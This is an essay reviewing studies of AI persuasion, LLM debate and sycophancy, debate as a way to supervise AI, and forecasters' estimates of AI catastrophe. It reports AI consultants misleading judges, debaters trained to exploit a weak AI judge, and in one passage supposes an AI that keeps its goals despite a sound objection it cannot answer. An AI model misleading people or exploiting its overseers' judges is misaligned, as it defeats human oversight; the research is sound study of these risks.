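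The constrained AI is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned persuadees to it at random, but shorter messages leave out explanations and examples as well as claims. When the researchers considered word count and claim count together, claim count was more strongly associated with persuasive effect. In their 2025 experiments, which covered 91,000 persuasive conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that telling LLMs to rely on information made them 27 percent more persuasive than basic instructions did. The changes that increased persuasion most also tended to increase the number of claims.

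Claim density could account for nearly all of AI's lead over humans. After adjustment for it, AI led by 0.9 points (interval −1.1 to 3.0). When the constrained AI was included, humans led by 1.4 points (−0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. A human who could make as many claims might do as well as AI. An experiment could test this by letting debaters paste in prepared claims.

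Another possibility was that AI persuades people by sounding certain. In the quiz experiment from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, heavier use of words such as "completely" seemed to explain part of the LLM's advantage over paid humans. But in the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead.

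### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations, but their data cannot distinguish between them. First, each extra claim may add a little to the case. Second, a persuader who makes more claims may be more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular person. For example, a nurse might be unmoved by a figure about life expectancy but change her mind over one about back injuries. Third, people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

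If AI wins only because a long list of claims impresses people, it should lose much of its advantage in an adversarial debate before a trained judge who assesses each argument. If it wins by eventually finding the right argument, it should keep more of its advantage, but it would have to defend that argument against an opponent. In the experiments, the person being persuaded could ignore 36 weak claims and respond to the one good one. A debate opponent could instead attack the weakest claim to discredit the rest. But an opponent with a few minutes to reply could not answer all 37, and many judges accept claims that go unanswered.

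Accuracy seems to have mattered little. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, R² fell to 0.75. With 13 data points, one or two unusual groups could produce a drop that large. Still, if only true claims had persuaded people, counting only those should have improved the prediction.

Inaccuracy had a near-zero correlation with suspicion of lying (r = 0.05), which suggests that persuadees barely noticed false claims. Their sense of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some of the LLMs were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were far less accurate, so this does not mean that AI won by being less truthful. A well-informed opponent would probably catch more of the false claims than these persuadees.

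### A fair handicap

Debaters also train to recall and organize facts quickly, as the rapid speeches of policy debate show. If quick recall is part of the skill, slowing AI down removes part of what the experiment was meant to measure. A chess program limited to examining as many positions as a grandmaster does would lose most of its games, but nobody would conclude that grandmasters are better than chess programs.

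The handicap is fair if the question is who argues better with the same number of words. The ordinary AI is a better test of who would win an argument by text message, because nothing will slow it down outside the laboratory. Spoken debates are closer to the first case, since both sides usually have equal time. The even result with the constrained AI also fits Llama 3.1's near-even record in full-length debates against experienced humans, though the judges and tasks were different.

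The constraint may have been harsher than it looks. A human debater spends most of those 95 seconds reading, thinking and rewriting, whereas the AI's delay was a random wait. An AI that used its 92 seconds to write ten versions of a 55-word message and criticize each one might have done better. The researchers had also told it to rely on information, which was the best strategy for long messages but may not be for short ones.

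### Debating without understanding

If AI persuades mainly by supplying claims, it might not need to follow the argument very well. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) tested this by having LLMs debate and then asking other LLMs to analyse the transcripts.

In 28 of the 51 debates, a person argued with GPT-4 Turbo, which had to follow a formal dialogue model, a set of rules for the moves a debater can make and how the opponent can answer. A debater could assert something, ask whether a claim was true, demand a reason, withdraw a commitment or tell the opponent to resolve a contradiction. Before each reply, GPT-4 Turbo wrote down what it thought its opponent's position and strategy were, then chose its own. It had instructions to concede if it ran out of arguments. In ten other debates, people argued with ordinary ChatGPT, and in the remaining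 13, GPT-4 Turbo debated GPT-4.

The human participants were amateurs, and the researchers encouraged them to choose topics they felt strongly about. About 11 percent of those who debated the rule-following LLM said they had changed their minds, which would be three people. Several participants found it hard to argue against, and two complained that it replied too fast to keep up with.

The researchers also turned the debates into audio, using two similar voices, so that neither side could benefit from tidy writing. Five listeners who did not know AI was involved reported changing their position 62 percent of the time. Ten others, who knew at least one speaker was an AI, did so about 34 percent of the time. With so few listeners, a couple of unusually open-minded people could account for much of the gap.

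Five professional annotators then read the transcripts. For each argument, they recorded whether the speaker gave reasons, whether those reasons were consistent and relevant and supported the conclusion, how convincing the argument was, and whether the speaker addressed counterarguments. They also scored the arguments and named a winner. Four LLMs (GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Phi-3.5 MoE) did the same.

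The LLMs judged the arguments badly. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.86. GPT-4o reached about 0.6 when judging whether reasons were consistent and relevant, but no LLM averaged more than about 0.3 over all the criteria. The LLMs often reported that a speaker had given no reasons when the annotators had found some. They also contradicted their own scores more often than people did. People named the debater they had given the higher total score as the winner 73 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the LLMs on average and less than 40 percent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

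De Wynter and Yuan's experiment shows that an LLM's fluency in debate is poor evidence that LLMs can assess arguments reliably. It does not establish their stronger conclusion, that LLMs can debate persuasively without understanding the debate. They used different LLMs for the analysis than for the debates, to prevent any LLM from favouring its own text, so the results do not show that GPT-4 Turbo misunderstood the debates it took part in. DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-3.5 often did not follow the required answer format, which may have lowered their scores. The annotators agreed poorly about who had won (0.41), and GPT-4o's agreement with their combined verdict was no worse (0.49). Many people also argue well without being able to label their premises.

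More recent LLMs can still make basic mistakes. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a system built on GPT-4.1 that was supposed to oppose a simulated user in a debate about the shape of the Earth but argued for the user's side. Human annotators failed the reply on all four of their criteria, while six frontier LLMs acting as judges passed it on all four. This single example doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

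### Sounding persuasive and winning by the rules

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive debaters seemed with how often they won under formal rules. Thirteen computer science students and nine LLM set-ups, three each for GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. A debater won if the opponent accepted the debater's opening claim or withdrew their own. Debates with no winner within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes if a human took part, were draws.

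The researchers then asked 3,234 people to compare short excerpts from the debates. All nine LLM set-ups ranked above all 13 students for persuasiveness. The LLMs ranked substantially lower on formal wins, and the students were competitive with them. Some set-ups divided the work among several LLM agents or gave them a database of political arguments, which widened the difference between the two rankings.

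This result doesn't clearly show that LLMs sound better than they argue, because the formal outcome depends on who gave way, whether or not they should have. A debater who refuses to concede anything can do no worse than a draw, while one who admits that a sound objection has defeated their opening claim loses at once. The LLMs may have argued worse than the students or just been more willing to concede. Only 48 of the debates involved a human, and in those GPT-4o classified each sentence as a formal move, so a misread sentence could have ended a debate.

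### Recognising and resisting fallacies

A debater has to notice when an objection rests on a fallacy and avoid being persuaded by it. LLMs seem reasonably good at noticing fallacies, at least in simple examples. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) reports that LLMs can detect fallacies using typical patterns of bad reasoning, although the patterns came from a collection of short, straightforward sentences that does not cover the full range of fallacies.

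Resisting a fallacy can be harder. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, asked LLMs factual questions with known answers. They discarded any question that an LLM answered wrongly, either at first or after seeing a false statement with no supporting argument. Then they gave the LLM up to three fallacious arguments for a wrong answer, repeating the question after each. An LLM passed if it never switched to a wrong answer.

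Larger models did better. Across all questions, the smallest version of Llama 3.1 passed about 60 percent of the time, the middle one 70 percent and the largest 77 percent. LLMs generally coped well with hasty generalisations and slippery slopes, but were weaker against equivocation, which uses one word in two senses, as in "a feather is light, and nothing light can be dark, so no feather is dark". Not all LLMs shared this weakness. On one of the four sets of questions, the largest Llama resisted equivocation only 19 percent of the time, but DeepSeek-V3 resisted it 92 percent of the time.

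On the same questions, GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority, which it resisted 39 percent of the time. Poor logic may not be the reason, because the arguments contained invented facts as well as fallacies, and an LLM that can't look anything up might reasonably defer to an invented expert. The researchers tested the commercial models in mid-2025, when GPT-4 was already two years old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest LLMs of late 2026.

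Some attacks on a speaker's character are fair. For example, a debater can reasonably ask whether a witness who praises a bridge owns shares in the company that built it. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) compared LLMs' replies to such attacks with those of human political debaters. It concludes that safety training leads LLMs to confuse legitimate questions about credibility with mere hostility. Giving an LLM a particular person's background made its replies more like the human ones, but according to the paper, this probably did not improve its reasoning.

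### Holding a position and giving one up

An LLM that answers objections well should change a wrong position when a critic has evidence, but keep a correct one when the critic merely insists. LLMs often fail to keep correct positions because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier findings that just asking "Are you sure?" made LLMs change their answers and become less accurate, and that ChatGPT often could not defend a correct answer against invalid arguments. The paper's own experiment separated the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of the alternative answer the user proposed. For short factual questions, almost all of the effect came from the alternative answer.

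In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) put LLMs under longer and more inventive pressure. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 on five facts: Madrid is the capital of Spain, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, the Earth is not flat, and 2 + 2 = 4. None of the challenges offered evidence against the facts. In one approach, the researchers got an LLM to agree that it and the user were partners, then told it that partners need shared beliefs. In another, they got an LLM to admit that it could not personally verify its sources, then asked how it could be sure of anything.

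Some of the older models eventually affirmed that the Earth is flat. The newer ones held out longer and rejected some of the tricks that had worked on their predecessors, but they still gave way on some facts under some lines of attack. The test was severe because the researchers were looking for any conversation that would succeed, and they counted an LLM as giving way if it merely suspended judgment. Conceding that nobody can be certain of the Moon landings would have counted as a failure. The results show that such conversations exist, but not how often an ordinary critic would find one.

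An LLM that holds its position at the first challenge may still give way later. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested four openly available LLMs with a further counter-argument. Nemotron 3 Super gave way least often at first, in 24 percent of cases, but its position then worsened 32 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small recovered about half the time. A debate with only one exchange could therefore rank these LLMs differently from a long one.

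An LLM has to respond to good objections, so training it to be stubborn is not a solution. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how well four small open models resisted bad objections and responded to good ones. When a model had answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered incorrectly, it received a reference note that supported the right answer, sometimes worded as the user's opinion.

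| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the note was worded as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the questions they got wrong were probably harder. Qwen3 came closest to keeping its correct answers and correcting its wrong ones, but even when given the evidence, it failed to correct nearly half of its mistakes.

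Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, which often made them worse at accepting evidence. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 gave up correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often. Training for both aims at once reduced the problem but did not remove it. They also found that many of the same internal components were active when the models gave up correct answers and when they corrected wrong ones, which may explain why it is hard to suppress one without the other.

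*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly argues that developers need to decide how far an LLM should defer to a user, because reducing sycophancy without making that choice explicit makes LLMs less responsive to context in general. A much larger LLM might be better at telling evidence from insistence. Researchers could test this by having experts raise sound and unsound objections with equal confidence and counting how many of each the LLM accepts.

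LLMs that debate each other tend to overestimate their chance of winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), LLMs put their chance at 73 percent on average at the start and 83 percent by the end, after hearing the opposing arguments. Only one side can win, so the average should be 50 percent. Even LLMs that debated a copy of themselves, and were told that their chance was 50 percent, had raised their estimate to 57 percent by the end.

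The same LLM might therefore give way to a user who has no argument and ignore an opponent who has a good one. This may be partly because of the role that researchers assign it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructed its AI debaters that winning was the main objective and forbade them to concede. An LLM that defends a hopeless position to the end of such a debate is following instructions, and nobody can tell from the transcript whether it would otherwise have conceded.

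## Debates in which one side is right

Most of the contests so far were about policies, where nobody could say which side was right. Other researchers have used questions with known answers, mainly to find out whether people could use debate to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their results also help to show how far someone should change their mind after losing an argument to an AI.

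### Overseeing AI through debate

Developers train many AI systems partly on human ratings, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for questions whose answers are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each answer the question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. The systems would train by debating each other many times, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself.

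The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best way to win, and a judge could get honest answers to questions far beyond their ability.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game that people can play. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. Alice says it is a cat, and Bob has to claim it is a dog. Each may show the judge a single pixel, and neither can fake the pixel they show.

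Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent something about those places too. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it and wins. Bob's first lie is easy, but every reply forces him into a more specific one, and the judge only has to check the last. The researchers played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

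A judge can check a very long calculation in the same way. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 primes below a million, and Bob disagrees. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice cannot lose if she told the truth, but if she lied, she loses to any opponent who always picks a wrong half.

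Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A judge who can only make quick checks can confirm the answer to any problem in the class NP by looking at one proposed solution. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much harder problems. But perfect play may require an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced versions of debate in which an honest debater needs far less computation, even against a dishonest one with far more.

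Under these rules, unlike those of ordinary debating, debaters choose their own answers, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's claims, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for leaving arguments unanswered. An AI that made 37 claims would give its opponent 37 chances to win, so making many claims would be much less of an advantage. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may struggle with this rule, because a debater's moving argument can stay convincing after the opponent has shown that a duller one from the same debater was misleading.

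The method also requires the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Two copies of the same AI meet this condition, but a human and a superintelligence would not. So even if debates between AIs reliably led judges to the truth, an AI that outargued a human could still be wrong.

Irving and colleagues also worried that judges would believe whatever they wanted to hear or would not understand the debate, and wrote that training an AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could judge accurately when the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. Researchers could not test this at the time because no AI could argue well enough in ordinary language.

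### Early tests with hidden stories

Researchers first imitated the gap between a clever AI and its judge by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to compare human debaters with GPT-4. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Debaters could quote short passages, which software confirmed were genuine. Most of the human debaters came from New York University's debate team. Human judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates between humans and 78 percent of debates between two copies of GPT-4.

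The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. The adviser argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge can ask questions but does not know whether the answer is right. In consultancy, judges were right 74 percent of the time with human advisers and 80 percent with GPT-4. With humans arguing, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy, by a margin that was only just statistically significant. With GPT-4, the results for debate and consultancy were too close to tell apart.

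Judges probably did well with GPT-4 as a consultant because it was a poor liar. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13 percent of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Adding an opponent helps little when the judge can already tell that the consultant is lying. AI has become much more persuasive since then, so the human results may now be the better guide to what an AI consultant could do.

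Two earlier experiments had found no benefit from debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports three explanations that Michael and colleagues gave for why their result differed: their debates were longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not see any of the story.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but made the AI debaters more persuasive. At each turn, an LLM wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy and 60 percent with no help.

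The researchers then varied how persuasive the AIs were, using LLMs as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Nobody had rewarded the debaters for telling the truth, so this is good evidence that lies are harder to defend. But the result depends heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

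### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges who already had opinions about the subject. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks do. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptical of those views.

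Each judge said whether a claim was true, took part in three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The judges could question the AIs, which had relevant sources to cite. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the three rounds.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
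| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

After the sessions, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. These gaps are presented as improvements in the paper's abstract, but debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gap was larger among mainstream judges because consultants misled them so often. These judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9 percent of consultancies and 8.6 percent of debates. The gap among sceptical judges was small enough to be due to chance.

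Even after a debate, judges were wrong three times in ten, and they were often overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and what turned out to be true. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than always saying 50 percent, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

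In a separate experiment, LLMs judged the same kind of debate. Those told to imitate particular people were right 78.5 percent of the time, and the others were right 69.8 percent of the time, about as often as the human judges. This suggested that AI judges might be able to replace human ones, but the results of a later experiment were less encouraging.

### Human and AI judges on unfamiliar science

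In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 human judges and several AI models on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, and had Claude Opus 4.5 play the debaters and the consultant. Each human judge saw only one session.

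One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. In the debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembered Concorde would know immediately that such flights existed, but any other judge had to choose between two confident accounts without the verified quotations that had helped Khan and colleagues' judges.

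Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among the 92 judges who saw a debate and were then asked about the same statements. Nineteen of them corrected a wrong answer, and four switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Among the 80 judges who talked to a consultant, 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 switched to one, so accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, which was more than it rose among the judges who saw a debate.

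An accuracy of 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing, and with so few judges it could be no better. Debate's final lead of about 9 points over consultancy could also be luck. The switches in judges' answers are more convincing, because debate mostly moved people towards the truth, while consultancy moved them in both directions about equally.

Groups did somewhat better. The researchers combined the votes of groups of three judges who had seen the same debate, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Other judges discussed the debate in a chat room before giving a final answer, but the discussion made almost no difference.

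The AI judges' results were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which may have been chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. These models already answered most questions correctly before the debates, so they had less room to improve than the human judges and more room to decline.

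The researchers also told some AI judges to start from a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never worked. Given such a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent after it. These figures may be weak evidence of how well it weighs arguments, because it might just have been playing the assigned role. Its instructions told it to answer from the assigned viewpoint, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons.

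AI judges on panels sometimes gave in to the majority. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers 16.5 percent of the time and wrong ones only 8.6 percent. On panels of different models with different personas, they abandoned correct answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent. Copies of one model seem to be poor at correcting each other, perhaps because they find the same bad arguments convincing.

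Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when judges have to revise an existing belief. They cite a 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which debate was consistently better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters were trained on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. The judge became more accurate on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

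### What a win is worth

Someone who has just lost an argument needs to know how likely the winner is to be right. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how often the winner would win if they were wrong.

Suppose a debater wins 90 percent of the time when right and 70 percent when wrong, and the listener starts out 50 percent confident that the debater is right. In 200 such debates, the debater would be right in 100 and win 90 of them, and would be wrong in 100 and win 70. The debater would be right in 90 of the 160 wins, so a win should raise the listener's confidence only to about 56 percent. A loss should change it more, lowering it to 25 percent, because the debater would lose 10 debates when right and 30 when wrong.

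| Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Credence after a win | Credence after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the listener learns nothing from the result about which side is right. A superintelligence could be in that position without ever having lied, because it would be good enough to win from either side. The listener might still have good reason to believe it, for example if its past claims had nearly always proved correct, but that reason would come from its record and not from the argument.

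In the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84 percent of sessions when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong, as calculated from the results Rahman and colleagues published. Someone who is 50 percent confident that the consultant is right should therefore become only 57 percent confident on learning that a judge agreed with it.

The judges whom a consultant talked out of their first answer did even worse, with 62 switching to the right answer and 71 to the wrong one. Consultants were more persuasive when they were right, persuading 75 percent of the judges who had at first disagreed with them, compared with 51 percent when they were wrong. But 63 percent of the judges who disagreed with their consultant had been right to begin with, so consultants had many more chances to mislead judges than to correct them.

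A better persuader's success can also be weaker evidence. In the quiz that Liu and colleagues ran, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won people over more often than paid humans did, but mostly because it was better at promoting wrong answers. From a starting point of 50 percent, its success should therefore raise a credence to only 66 percent, compared with 71 percent for the humans. (Some people would have chosen the right answer without any persuasion, so these figures do not measure the quality of the arguments alone.)

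Winning a debate is stronger evidence that a side is right when its opponent is equally capable. If two copies of an AI debate and judges are right 70 percent of the time, the side with the truth wins 70 percent of debates, so someone who was 50 percent confident in the winning side beforehand should become 70 percent confident. A person who has lost an argument to an AI could therefore ask another copy to attack the winning case before deciding what to believe. This would help less if both copies had overlooked the same thing.

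Listeners rarely know how often an AI would win when wrong. They could estimate it by having a friend pick questions with known answers, tell the AI which side to argue, and keep the answers hidden until the end. If the AI convinced them of half the false answers, they would know to be careful, though the rate might be quite different on another subject.

### Arguments one cannot rebut

In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that people are often right to ignore arguments they cannot answer. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and finding it convincing. He then found the critics just as convincing, and the same happened with further rounds of replies. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so finding one convincing was no evidence that it was right.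 He went back to believing what most experts believed. By his own assessment, he was in the last row of the table.

It is often sensible to reject an argument without having found its flaw, because a listener who can't find one in a few minutes may simply know too little. A pupil who sees an algebraic proof that 1 equals 2 is right to reject it before finding the line that divides by zero. Caution is more justified against an AI that can produce a dozen new arguments while its opponent is still thinking about the first.

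A listener who ignores every argument they cannot answer also rejects sound ones. Suppose a doctor hears ten arguments against her usual treatments that she cannot answer, and only one is sound. If she ignores all ten, she avoids nine mistakes, but she may go on giving patients a harmful drug for years. Deferring to experts doesn't help if they are making the same mistake. Alexander limits the policy to carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases.

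The experiments suggest that refusing to change one's mind works better against a lone persuader than after a debate. If all the judges who disagreed with a COVID-19 consultant had kept their initial views, 71 would have avoided a mistake and 62 would have missed a correction. If the 92 judges who saw a debate about science had done the same, four would have avoided a mistake and 19 would have missed a correction.

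A middle course is to look for a part of the argument that someone can check. A judge who doubts both stories about supersonic flight can look up when Concorde entered service. The doctor can ask a colleague who disagrees with the argument to read it, or look for the trial it relies on. She can also take easy precautions, such as monitoring her patients more closely, before deciding whether to believe the argument.

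An AI that people often tried to trick would also have good reason to adopt Alexander's policy. It might then keep acting the same way even after a critic raised a sound objection to its goals that it couldn't answer.

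## What happened when people argued about AI risk with numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, ran two projects, in 2022 and 2023, in which participants gave probabilities for an AI catastrophe and argued about them for weeks or months. In both, they ended almost as far apart as they had started. If stating credences helps people settle disagreements, it should help most in conditions like these, where people are skilled at it and have time to argue.

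### The persuasion tournament of 2022

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events in the next year or two. The others were mostly experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would converge on good predictions.

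Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and wrote up their reasons. FRI offered prizes for persuasive reasons. Accuracy was harder to reward, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then. For questions about years after 2030, FRI therefore asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and gave the highest scores to those who came closest.

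This method, called reciprocal scoring, rewards people for knowing what others think, even if the others are wrong. The best scorers gave lower estimates of the danger, but that may not mean the danger is low. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, points out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

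The median estimates for AI were as follows.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

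Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesians methodically weighing the evidence. They find it less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when events would not soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding could also arise without bias, since someone may sincerely believe that the danger will come only from systems that nobody has built yet.

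The format may also have been to blame. In comments on FRI's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate and had wanted calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. One commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

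About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. So a different set of AI experts might have given a very different median.

The estimates may depend on how the questions were worded. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An FRI employee thought the wording had probably affected tournament participants less, because the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect would matter for estimates below 1 percent.

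Superforecasters' expectation that powerful AI would arrive later explains little of why they were less worried than experts. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could replace human labour or had transformed the world to a similar degree. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 1 percent, and the experts' was 6 percent. Without this assumption, their estimates of extinction from AI had been 0.225 and 2 percent. Both groups were more worried under the assumption, but the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

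The two groups agreed much more about what to do. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among various dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. So if the next step is to fund some research, it may not matter much whether the risk is 0.4 or 3 percent.

### Two months of structured disagreement

One explanation for the result was that participants had not thought about AI for long enough. Scott Alexander suggested that many had hardly encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. FRI tried to test this explanation in April and May 2023, in a project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

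The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were mostly researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for evidence that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

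| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

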